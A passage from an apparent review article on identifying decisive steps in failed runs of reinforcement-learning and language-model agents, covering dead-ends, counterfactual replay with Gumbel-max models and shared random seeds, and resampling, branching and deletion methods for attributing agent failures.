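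A perfect programmer with enough time could probably have rescued most of these runs by undoing the changes and starting again. The agent solved the same tasks about 44% of the time from a fresh start. So a point of no return means that this agent is very unlikely to recover within its remaining steps, even if a better one could.

There are also options in between. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) looks for changes that would have prevented a simulated car's failure. It first tries changes specific to the planner, the program that chooses the car's path, and then changes that don't depend on the planner. Planner-specific changes could have prevented about half of the failures. A developer can use those cases directly to adjust the planner, while the other avoidable failures may point to a weakness in the whole type of planner.

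### Dead-ends and the last chance to avoid them

In a dead-end, even perfect play fails, so every action has an optimistic bound of 0 and the rank is 0. Tappler and colleagues, in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), call such states bad states. They define a boundary state as one that is not yet bad but has an action that might lead to a bad state. When a run enters a dead-end, the decision just before it was made in a boundary state and was the last that could have prevented failure.

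Their method finds boundary states in the video game Super Mario Bros. without a full model. A search program plays the game, backs up whenever Mario dies, and tries another action until it finds a route to the goal. The points on that route where it had to back up are boundary states. The researchers then start the trained agent at or near those points. They see no use in starting it in a bad state, where it can only fail.

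This search takes many attempts if the game involves chance. The program has to repeat an action 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that follows it 10% of the time. The definition also covers Spielberg and Azaria's empty road. This is a bigger problem for a supervisor, who would get an alarm every time, than for a tester, who can rule out a sudden swerve with one query.

Nobody can restart a patient, so Fatemi and colleagues had to estimate medical dead-ends from hospital records. With their reward of −1 for death, the optimal Q-value of a treatment has a direct meaning:

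*−Q(s, a) = P(next state is a dead-end) + P(immediate death) + P(later death despite the best treatment)*

The sum is the lowest possible risk of death after that treatment. The proposed rule is to choose a treatment with a probability of at most 1 + *Q(s, a)*. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. A policy can therefore avoid a bad treatment without knowing the best one, but the rule fails inside a dead-end, where it forbids every treatment.

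In practice, the test is much looser than requiring a Q-value of −1 for every treatment. Fatemi and colleagues raise a red flag when the median estimated Q-value across the 25 treatments is −0.25 or lower and a second network's median estimate of the chance of recovery is 75% or lower. They use the median because estimates for rarely used treatments can be badly wrong. By this test, 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

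Some of those patients may still have had a chance. If most treatments are dangerous but one would work, the median can raise a red flag even though the next decision is extremely important. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating the flags as exact dead-ends.

To look for the last chance, the researchers aligned the records of 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors at each patient's first flag. The estimates for both groups began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the flag and diverged only after it. The treatments doctors gave also scored well below the five safest options, so the researchers suggest that better treatments were available. But doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs rose sharply at the same turning point. Doctors may have been responding to signs of decline that the records don't fully capture, which would make the treatments look more harmful than they were.

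Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the original estimates are too optimistic. They replace the expected return with the average over the worst outcomes and add a penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the data. Their warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating survivors from non-survivors, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. The penalty alone raised it to 0.77, so much of the improvement may come from correcting overoptimistic estimates.

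Averaging over the worst outcomes also changes what the score means. The true return is 0 if the patient lives and −1 if the patient dies. If the risk of death is 10% even under the best treatment, the worst tenth of outcomes are all deaths, so an exact worst-tenth score would be −1. A patient in a dead-end, whom no treatment can save, would get the same score. Such a score may give doctors more time to act, but it can't be used to tell these two patients apart.

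## Is a re-run from a saved state a true counterfactual?

Several of the measures so far involve going back to a state, changing the agent's action and letting it continue. If the environment or the policy is partly random, each new run also draws new random outcomes. Averaging over many runs therefore answers the interventional question of what usually happens when the agent acts differently in that state.

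Someone investigating a particular failure may instead want to know whether, for example, a late shipment would have arrived on time by another road, with the same traffic and breakdowns. This is a counterfactual question in the strict sense, because it changes the action but keeps the chance events the same. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point out that such questions arise in malpractice law, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the lapse in care.

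When nothing is random, as with a deterministic policy in a deterministic Atari game, both questions have the same answer. Otherwise the answers can differ greatly.

### Same averages, different counterfactuals

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each choice succeeds half the time. The agent goes left and fails. On average the choice makes no difference, so its random-action loss is zero. But the chance that going right would have succeeded in this episode depends on how the two actions share their luck. The success rates are the same in all three of these situations:

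| Situation | Both would succeed | Only left | Only right | Neither | Chance that right would have worked, given that left failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors to a house where someone is home half the time | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Two independent slot machines | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1/2 |
| Two cups, one of which hides a ball | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |

The agent can take only one action per episode, so nobody sees both results. However many episodes a researcher collects, each action will show a 50% success rate, and the researcher cannot tell which row is correct. Other ways of sharing luck between the actions give every value in between. *TACC* (2026) notes that infinitely many joint distributions are consistent with the same two marginal distributions. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows that even randomised experiments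 cannot falsify many counterfactual statements, and recommends that analysts choose their assumption openly.

One possible assumption is that the results of the two actions are independent. This is a claim about how the world works, and it is true for the slot machines but false for the doors and the cups. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Robins and Greenland made this assumption in 2000 when they defended counterfactuals against the statistician Philip Dawid.

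Success rates can sometimes narrow the answer. Let *p* be the success rate of the action the agent took and *q* that of the alternative. After a failure, the chance that the alternative would have succeeded lies between these limits, which follow from a formula in Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*:

*lowest = max(0, (q − p)/(1 − p))*

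*highest = min(1, q/(1 − p))*

When the agent's action and the alternative each work 50% of the time, the probability that the alternative would have prevented the failure could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. When the agent's action works 10% of the time and the alternative 95%, that probability is between 94% and 100%, so an investigator can be fairly sure that the alternative would have prevented it.

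The ambiguity also disappears when we average over episodes. In the cups example, going right would have turned every failure into a success and every success into a failure. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that averaging what a new policy would have earned in each recorded episode gives the policy's ordinary expected return. Assumptions about luck therefore affect which episodes we blame on a decision, but not how much the decision matters on average.

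### Replaying an episode with the same luck

To answer the strict question, researchers use a structural causal model. It treats each outcome as a fixed function of its causes and a noise variable that contains all the luck:

*next state = f(state, action, noise)*

The analyst infers the noise from what happened, changes the action, and applies the function again with the same noise. Choosing the function is difficult because many functions produce the same probabilities.

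In an example from Oberst and Sontag, one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and another leads to them with probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. One way to sample an outcome is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths for each action and pick a random point. Suppose the agent takes the first action and gets outcome 2, so the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same point gives outcome 3 under the other action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4.

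Outcome 3 is a strange answer here, because the other action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from *i* to *j* only if the other action multiplies the probability of *j* by a larger factor than the probability of *i*. In the example, the factors are 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so outcome 2 can change only to outcome 4.

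They then propose a function that meets this condition, the Gumbel-max model. Each possible outcome *j* gets a score of *log pⱼ + gⱼ*, where *pⱼ* is its probability and *gⱼ* is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score happens. With this kind of noise, each outcome wins with exactly the right probability. A replay takes four steps:

1. Draw noise values under which the outcome that actually happened has the highest score.
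2. Keep this noise, but replace the old probabilities with those of the new action.
3. See which outcome now has the highest score.
4. Continue to the next time step with the noise inferred for that step, and repeat the whole replay with other noise values that fit the record.

In the left-or-right example, both actions have the same probabilities, so no score changes and the agent fails again. Gumbel-max therefore puts the chance of rescue at 0, which is correct for the doors but wrong for the slot machines and the cups. If going right succeeded 80% of the time, Gumbel-max would give 60%, although any chance from 60% to 100% would fit the data. For a single step with two possible outcomes, Gumbel-max always gives the lowest chance of rescue consistent with the data, so an investigator who relies on it may miss avoidable failures.

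### The patients who "would have lived"

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simulation of sepsis with four vital signs and three treatments. The simulated doctors followed a nearly optimal policy but took a random alternative action 5% of the time. From 1,000 simulated patients, the researchers estimated a model of the disease and used it to train a new treatment policy. They hid each patient's glucose level and whether the patient had diabetes, so the new policy was worse than the doctors'.

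The new policy scored better on two standard methods of evaluating a policy from records. It also scored better on average across the counterfactual replays, because these used the same flawed model. Oberst and Sontag then replayed each patient's record five times under the new policy and took the most common result. About 10% of the patients died in the record but were most often discharged in the replays.

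These were the cases to show to an expert. In one example, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model's inputs didn't include glucose, and it had learned that patients usually go home if the other three signs are normal and treatment stops.

The predicted recoveries were false, but they led to the discovery of the flaw. This is a sensible way to use counterfactuals, since a doctor can check a claim about a specific patient against information the model lacks. The experiment doesn't establish whether shared luck was necessary. Oberst and Sontag didn't compare their selection with a random sample of deaths, or with patients for whom fresh simulations predicted recovery, and either might have exposed the same problem.

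### Changing at most *k* actions

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses the Gumbel-max model to search for a better sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most *k* places. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and each number of changes still available, it compares keeping the recorded action with making the best change, which uses one of the *k* changes. The result is a policy rather than a fixed sequence, because the noise is only partly known and the replay may reach different states.

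With *k* = 2, this search can find pairs of changes that help only when made together, such as opening both valves in the earlier example when the agent left both closed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied it to the records of 73 patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each patient had 10 to 20 weekly sessions, and the therapist chose one of 11 themes for each session. Changing up to three of these choices improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. The researchers suggest that most therapists' choices were close to optimal.

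For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The changes were concentrated in three sessions, the first of which came just as the patient began to get worse. The algorithm recommended replacing some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very hard when symptoms are severe.

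The small average improvement is weaker evidence about the therapists than it seems. Gumbel-max tends to preserve the recorded outcome, so a different assumption about luck might have produced larger gains from the same data. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model.

A successful change also doesn't mean the original action was a mistake. The search uses knowledge of chance outcomes that nobody had at the time. In the cups example, looking under the left cup was as good a choice as any, even though looking under the right one would have worked. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that even an optimal policy can produce actions that look suboptimal in retrospect. A supervisor who wants to correct bad decisions therefore needs the interventional comparison as well.

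### Objections to Gumbel-max

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show that counterfactual stability can allow answers it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a patient's outcome is "bad", "better" or "best". The probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50% without treatment, and 20%, 20% and 60% with it. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, and an untreated patient's outcome was "better". Stability still allows that the patient would have had a bad outcome with treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not of "bad". Gumbel-max gives this a probability of about 6%.

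A model that preserves the order of the outcomes avoids the problem. *TACC* uses Gumbel-max for unordered categories and a single shared noise value for ordered ones. If the three outcomes are segments of a line from worst to best, the patient's noise value was a point between 0.2 and 0.5. With treatment, a point in that range has a two-thirds chance of giving "better", a one-third chance of giving "best", and no chance of giving "bad".

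Haugh and Singal also show that Gumbel-max is not the only model that satisfies stability, a question Oberst and Sontag had left open. Choosing Gumbel-max therefore requires a further assumption. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, choose from a wider family of models by a numerical criterion, such as the lowest variance when estimating a treatment's effect. That is useful for estimating averages, but low variance is not evidence that the model describes how luck really works.

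Haugh and Singal instead calculate the highest and lowest answers possible under any permitted model. In their example, a woman died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, and a court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. Giving the court a range is more honest than giving it a single number, though it may be less satisfying.

Lally and colleagues derive such ranges for every step of a recorded run. The ranges can be too wide to use without further assumptions, so the researchers require stability and add their own condition that an outcome which was possible but didn't happen cannot become more likely in the replay. Gumbel-max can violate this condition. In one small example, it raises the probability of such an outcome from 60% to 65%.

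They then look for the policy with the best guaranteed reward across all the permitted models. In the game Frozen Lake, this policy's worst-case reward averaged 37, compared with 3 for the policy based on Gumbel-max. Their policy was bound to score higher because it maximises worst-case reward, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on an untestable assumption. When they averaged over many permitted models instead, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better.

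A later paper by the same group, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. For each of 100 recorded runs in a grid world, it calculates lower and upper limits on the reward a better policy would have received. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 runs, the limits averaged 183 and 398. A million runs narrowed them to 241 and 389. Even with the exact probabilities they were 249 and 387, so more data of this kind cannot close the gap.

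The 2026 paper also reverses the search of Tsirtsis and colleagues by finding the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees a chosen expected reward under every permitted model. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, one change was enough to avoid the fire in most replays, but reaching the goal took two. Gumbel-max often gave too small a number. With many outcomes and steps, it can evidently overestimate the chance of a rescue, even though it gives the lowest possible estimate when there are only two outcomes.

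### What shared random seeds can do

Researchers don't have to infer the noise in a simulator, because it comes from a random number generator. They can restart the generator from the same seed to get the same sequence of numbers.

Even someone who cares only about averages can benefit from this. If the returns with and without a changed action each have variance *σ²*, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, then

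*variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)*

With separate luck, *ρ* is 0. If shared luck raises it to 0.9, the same precision takes a tenth as many pairs of runs. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports savings of more than tenfold in some simulations of health and disease. Sharing luck can also reduce precision. In a simulation of the two cups, *ρ* would be −1, and the variance would be twice as high as with separate luck.

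However, reusing a seed does not guarantee that each event gets the same random number. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated vaccination campaign. For each vaccinated person, the program draws an extra random number to decide whether the vaccine works. Every later event then gets a number that would otherwise have gone to a different event, so people far from the campaign may fall ill or recover for reasons unrelated to it. The same thing can happen in a game if firing a shot uses a random number that would otherwise have determined an enemy's next move.

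The remedy is to calculate each random number from the identity of the event it decides, such as a meeting between two particular people at a particular time. Adding an event then doesn't change the random numbers for other events. Klein and colleagues also remove the noise that misaligned numbers cause, so they can compare the same simulated individual across two scenarios.

With properly matched events, a re-run is a true counterfactual about the program. It is also true of the real world only if the program links the outcomes of different choices in the same way that reality does. A programmer could use a random number *u* to decide whether going left succeeds, and either *u* or 1 − *u* to decide whether going right does. Both versions would give the same average results, but one would behave like the doors and the other like the cups.

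### Keeping the luck in generated text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random using those probabilities. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, implemented the sampler as a Gumbel-max model for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They save the state of the random number generator at each token, so after changing a word they can regenerate the rest of the text with the same random noise at each position.

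In one test, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island but loses everything she loves. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and had Llama regenerate the text that followed. With fresh sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. Reusing the original noise kept it the same for longer, but Maeve then wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Across 4,000 edited answers to ordinary questions, text generated with the original noise was also closer to the original, on average, than text generated with fresh noise.

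When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in probability can reverse their order, and everything after that may differ. The story therefore doesn't show that the captain's name is a critical decision. Finding out whether the name affects how stories usually end would require generating many stories with each name.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) infers the sampling noise from a finished sentence, so it doesn't need a saved generator state, and then replays that noise in an altered model. After an edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, 55% of the replayed sentences about the museum placed it in Rome, and 45% still placed it in Paris. The edit also changed unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Shared noise is well suited to detecting such side effects, because separately sampled sentences would usually differ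 even without an edit.

Both methods match noise by position in the text. If the altered version uses one extra token to say the same thing, all the later noise is matched to different words, much as in the vaccination example. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that tokens are the wrong level for studying an agent's actions, and works with categories of meaning instead. In a choice-based game and two writing tasks, its counterfactual actions were more consistent in meaning with the original actions than those from token-level methods.

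Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the need for shared noise. On this view, a language model's sampling is meant to be truly random, so there is no hidden noise to preserve, and re-running the model on the changed text gives a correct counterfactual. Beckers regards counterfactual stability as an optional preference for answers close to the original. It may help someone who wants to edit a story lightly, but it hinders a search for small changes that lead to a very different result.

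Beckers's argument is persuasive for the model's sampling, because a different sampler with the same probabilities would give different counterfactuals, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over another. The argument applies less well to an agent's surroundings. If a website was down during the original run, that is a fact about the episode, but a fresh run the next day may not reproduce it. Saving the sampler's state doesn't help, because that state doesn't record how the website would have answered a request the agent never sent.

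## How are decisive steps found in language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a shell command or a sentence of reasoning. Its vocabulary typically has more than 100,000 tokens, so there are at least 10⁵⁰ possible strings of ten tokens, almost all of them nonsense. If a uniformly random string replaces one of the agent's commands, the environment will usually return an error and the agent will try again. Random-action loss would then measure the loss from a wasted turn, which is much the same at most steps and therefore a poor guide to which decisions matter.

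Researchers therefore need sensible replacements. They can sample again from the same model, as Shen and colleagues did, ask a stronger model for an action, or delete something the agent has read and see how it reacts. Sampling again shows how much the outcome depends on choices the agent could easily have made differently. A stronger model's action shows whether a better choice would have saved the run, which is close to correctable loss. Deletion shows which information the agent relied on.

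### Rewriting one sentence of reasoning

Many language models reason in writing before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, treat each sentence of this reasoning as a decision. They took ten maths problems that a model with 14 billion parameters solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. To measure the importance of a sentence *S*, they follow four steps:

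1. Keep everything before *S* and have the model continue 100 times, each time writing a new sentence *T* in place of *S*.
2. Keep *S* as well and have the model continue another 100 times.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 in which *T* means much the same as *S*.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Without step 3, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would look unimportant, because most comparisons would be between *S* and a paraphrase of it. Bogdan and colleagues convert each sentence to a vector and count *T* as different if its similarity to *S* is below the median for pairs of sentences in their data.

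They compare the answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

*importance(S) = Σₓ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))*

Here *p(x)* is the share of continuations without *S* that end in answer *x*, and *q(x)* is the share with *S*. If the two distributions are the same, the importance is 0. If continuations without *S* split evenly between two answers, but those with *S* give the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10%, the importance is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

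This score counts any change in the answers, so a sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another can score highly. It is also unreliable when the model rarely writes anything but *S*, because few continuations then survive step 3, and *p* might be estimated from only ten answers. If one of those answers never occurs in the other set, the formula gives infinity unless the researcher adjusts the zero counts.

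An older method, which needs less compute, interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, sentences containing calculations changed the answers most. But the method understates the importance of the decisions that lead to those calculations. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five digits becomes four binary digits, but the first 6 becomes 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. Suppose the model overlooks that zero and arrives at 20, then decides to check by converting the number to decimal. If it has to answer right after that decision, it will probably still say 20. The method then attributes the whole correction to the conversion, even though the decision to check made the conversion almost certain.

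When the model can finish its reasoning, this method attributes the effect of a check to the decision to check. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the network to measure how strongly later text draws on each sentence. These measurements correlated positively with the resampling results, but only at about 0.2. Some disagreement is natural because the measures capture partly different effects. The main analysis covers 20 solutions by one model, on problems chosen because the result was uncertain, so the finding about planning may not hold for tasks that a model nearly always solves.

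The method takes a lot of computation. Continuing 100 times from each of 144 sentences produces 14,400 continuations. At about 2,100 tokens each, half the length of an average solution, analysing a single solution takes roughly 30 million tokens. Reasoning has no effect outside the text, so a researcher can restart it from any sentence. Restarting an agent that uses tools also requires restoring its environment, which is a good reason to test fewer steps.

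### Trying a stronger model's action

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, start from runs in which an agent has failed. The agent is a model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web, reads files and runs code. Their method looks for steps where a different action would have led to success:

1. At each step of the failed run, a stronger model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) proposes five alternative actions.
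2. The stronger model scores the agent's own action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
3. The agent continues to the end from each alternative that scored above 0.65.
4. If any of these branches succeeds, the step counts as critical.

The agent itself is the continuation policy, so an alternative counts only if this agent can make use of it. A good move that only the stronger model could follow up on would fail at step 3.

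Li, Zeng and colleagues then train the agent to prefer the successful alternative over its original action. On GAIA-Text-103, which has 103 questions that require research and several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 49.5%. The best competing training method reached 44.6%, or about five fewer correct answers. With so few questions, the gain over the starting model is much more convincing than the lead over the competing method.

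They also report that the method needs supervision at only 16% of steps. This figure seems to be the ratio of the 671 training examples that passed both the scoring and the branch test to the 4,126 that passed the scoring alone. If so, it measures how strict the branch test is rather than how many of an agent's decisions are critical.

### How often does a branch succeed by luck?

One successful branch is weak evidence that the original action was a mistake. The agent's later choices are partly random, so it might also have succeeded after repeating the original action. Suppose such a plain re-run succeeds 30% of the time, and none of the five alternatives is any better. The chance that at least one of the five branches succeeds is

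*1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83*

The procedure would therefore mark the step as critical 83% of the time, even though the choice there makes no difference. The chance of this kind of error depends on the success rate and the number of branches:

| Success rate of a plain re-run | 1 branch | 3 branches | 5 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% |

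A long run has many steps where such errors can occur. Even with a success rate of 5%, testing ten irrelevant steps with five branches each has a 92% chance of marking at least one of them as decisive.

A failed run can easily succeed on a second try, because the agent makes all its later choices again. Suppose a run failed because of a slip at step 7 that the agent makes in only one run out of ten. A re-run from any of steps 1 to 6 will probably avoid the slip, whatever action the agent takes at that step, so all six steps would look critical.

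Li, Zeng and colleagues report no control in which the agent repeats its own action and continues, so readers can't tell how many of their 671 examples come from branches that succeeded by chance. They show that the branch test is useful for training, since accuracy was only 43.6% without it. But this doesn't prove that the marked steps were decisive, because imitating a stronger model may help at any step, and even a branch that succeeded by chance shows that the agent can finish the task from there.

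Canale and Soulis (2026) do run this control in *ReplayRCA*. They simulated an online shop's back office, where agents pay refunds, cancel orders and adjust the stock. They selected 62 failed runs on tasks where the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, and excluded runs that often recovered when restarted at the first irreversible action. Even so, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when it repeated its original action at a randomly chosen step and carried on. They also cite another dataset in which unguided re-runs repaired 6.9% of failures. If every run had the same success rate, five branches per step would wrongly mark 80% of irrelevant steps as decisive at the 27.7% rate, and 30% at the 6.9% rate. Real rates vary between runs, which makes these errors somewhat less common.

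Their score, causal repair, subtracts the agent's own chance of recovery:

*causal repair = (success rate after the new action) − (success rate after the original action)*

Each rate comes from five continuations of the same restored state. In the example with the slip at step 7, a change at step 3 would give about 90% for both rates, so the score would be close to zero.

In one of the failed runs, the agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Seven models suggested a better email at step 43, which raised the number of successful continuations from one in five to five in five. Another model changed a refund at step 42. None of the five continuations with the changed refund succeeded, compared with three of the five in which the agent repeated its original refund. The proposed correction therefore scored −60 points.

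Five continuations on each side are still too few to judge most individual steps. To reliably detect an increase in the success rate from 30% to 60%, a researcher would need about 40 on each side. Canale and Soulis can draw firmer conclusions from averages over all 62 runs.

### One alternative per step

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use just one branch for each step they test. They train coding agents to fix software bugs. In each training run, they choose up to four steps, favouring those where the agent's choice of action has high entropy and those that edit files or run commands. They restore the state before each chosen step, draw a different action from the agent's own distribution, and let the agent finish. The training signal for the original action is

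*signal = R(original run) − R(alternative run)*

where *R* is 1 if the finished code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this estimates the Q-value of the original action minus the average Q-value of the other actions the agent might have taken. It is the one-step criticality formula, with the agent's own policy (excluding the original action) as the baseline.

A single pair of runs is weak evidence that a choice mattered. If the choice makes no difference and the agent succeeds 40% of the time either way, the two results will still differ 48% of the time. In one example from Li, Wang and colleagues, the agent read a test file early on and fixed the bug. In the alternative run, it read the documentation instead and failed. The method gives full credit to reading the test file, but the agent might have failed for an unrelated reason. They acknowledge that a single pair doesn't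 establish what an individual action contributed.

This is less of a problem in training, where random errors tend to average out over up to 96,000 pairs. The trained agent solved 41.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained for the same time on the same hardware without branches. An engineer trying to explain one failure can't rely on this averaging and would have to run many more branches from the same step.

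Choosing steps by entropy also misses confident mistakes. If the agent takes the same wrong action nearly every time, the entropy is low and the method skips the step, even though a stronger model could propose the right action there.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) also draws new actions from the agent's own policy, but measures how the whole distribution of outcomes changes. When steps interact, it uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every possible order of resampling the steps. In the earlier example with two valves that can each stop the flow, setting one valve by coin toss doesn't change the success rate, but setting both that way lowers it by 25 percentage points. Each valve therefore gets a score of 12.5 points, whereas testing them one at a time would give both zero. So far the evidence comes from synthetic examples with known answers, so it is unclear how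 well the method works on real agents.

### Deleting what the agent has read

An agent's decisions also depend on what it has read. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) tested an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage alone wasn't enough to answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

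To look for documents that help an agent search but don't help a reader who sees nothing else, one study deleted each document an agent had read, one at a time, and re-ran the search from that point. It scored each document by the combined effect of its deletion on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. Over 23,322 deletions, this score was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with how much the document helped the isolated reader. About 35.7% of the deleted documents were "bridge" documents, which seemed to help the agent but not the isolated reader.

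Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that only 3.3% of the documents helped the isolated reader at all, so we would expect a bridge share of about 35.7% even if the two scores were unrelated.

The experiment also lacks a control for deletion itself. Removing any passage changes the agent's input, and even an irrelevant change can lead to different searches. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the final answer (by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the next search (by 0.05), while adding 0.13 turns. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so many of the documents may have looked essential only because a random change happened to do harm. Random variation would also push the correlation towards zero. Replacing the document with an irrelevant one of similar length would help separate the effect of its content from the effect of any change.

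Another result supports the explanation more directly. Names that helped distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the Linda Lingle example, although it doesn't show that the agent would have failed without those names.

*AGORA* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) deletes an earlier step, both the action and its result, and checks whether the agent's next action changes. This takes much less computation than finishing every run. It samples four next actions with the step and four without it, and scores the step by the share of pairs that differ. With only one pair, random variation could be mistaken for criticality.

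But more samples don't remove the problem. Suppose the agent chooses evenly between two actions whether or not the earlier step is included. On average, half of the pairs will differ, so an irrelevant step scores about 50%. One could correct this by subtracting the share of pairs that differ when both samples include the step. Zhang and Sun use their scores to shorten an agent's history, where such errors may only mean keeping an unneeded step. The errors would matter more to someone who wanted to know which step had influenced the agent.

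Zhang and Sun also show why it is better to delete whole steps than individual words. They tested tools that shorten a text by dropping predictable words, in 17 combinations of tool, task environment and language model. The average reward was at most 0.05 in every one. The tools removed brackets and action words, which made the commands invalid. Like failures with random strings, these failures reveal little about which decisions matter.

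Deleting a step from the agent's history doesn't undo the step's effects on the environment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) emphasizes the difference between what an agent sees and the actual state of its environment. If the agent has overwritten a file, deleting that step leaves the agent with the overwritten file and no record of the change. To measure the mistake's total effect, a researcher has to restart the run from a point before the mistake.

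The apparent source of a claim can affect whether a model corrects it. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, in the same words, in a message from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

### Asking a model to name the decisive step

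It takes much less compute to show a language model the record of a failed run and ask where the run went wrong. The 2025 Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, with the decisive step labeled in each run. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines this step as the earliest critical error that caused the failure.

Language models are still poor at identifying the decisive step in a failed run. *ReCast* (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash examine failed runs step by step, using Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. They named the labelled step between 11% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the data. *ReCast* didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, so these results don't show how well those models can do this.

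Decisive steps are hard to find partly because a failure may have more than one. Suppose an agent overlooks a policy memo at step 10 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the memo or correcting the refund could save the run. If only step 10 is labeled as decisive, a model that picks step 40 gets no credit, even though correcting the refund there would work.

A method can also score well against labels by using a shortcut. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. The shortcut did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step researchers could confirm by replaying the run.

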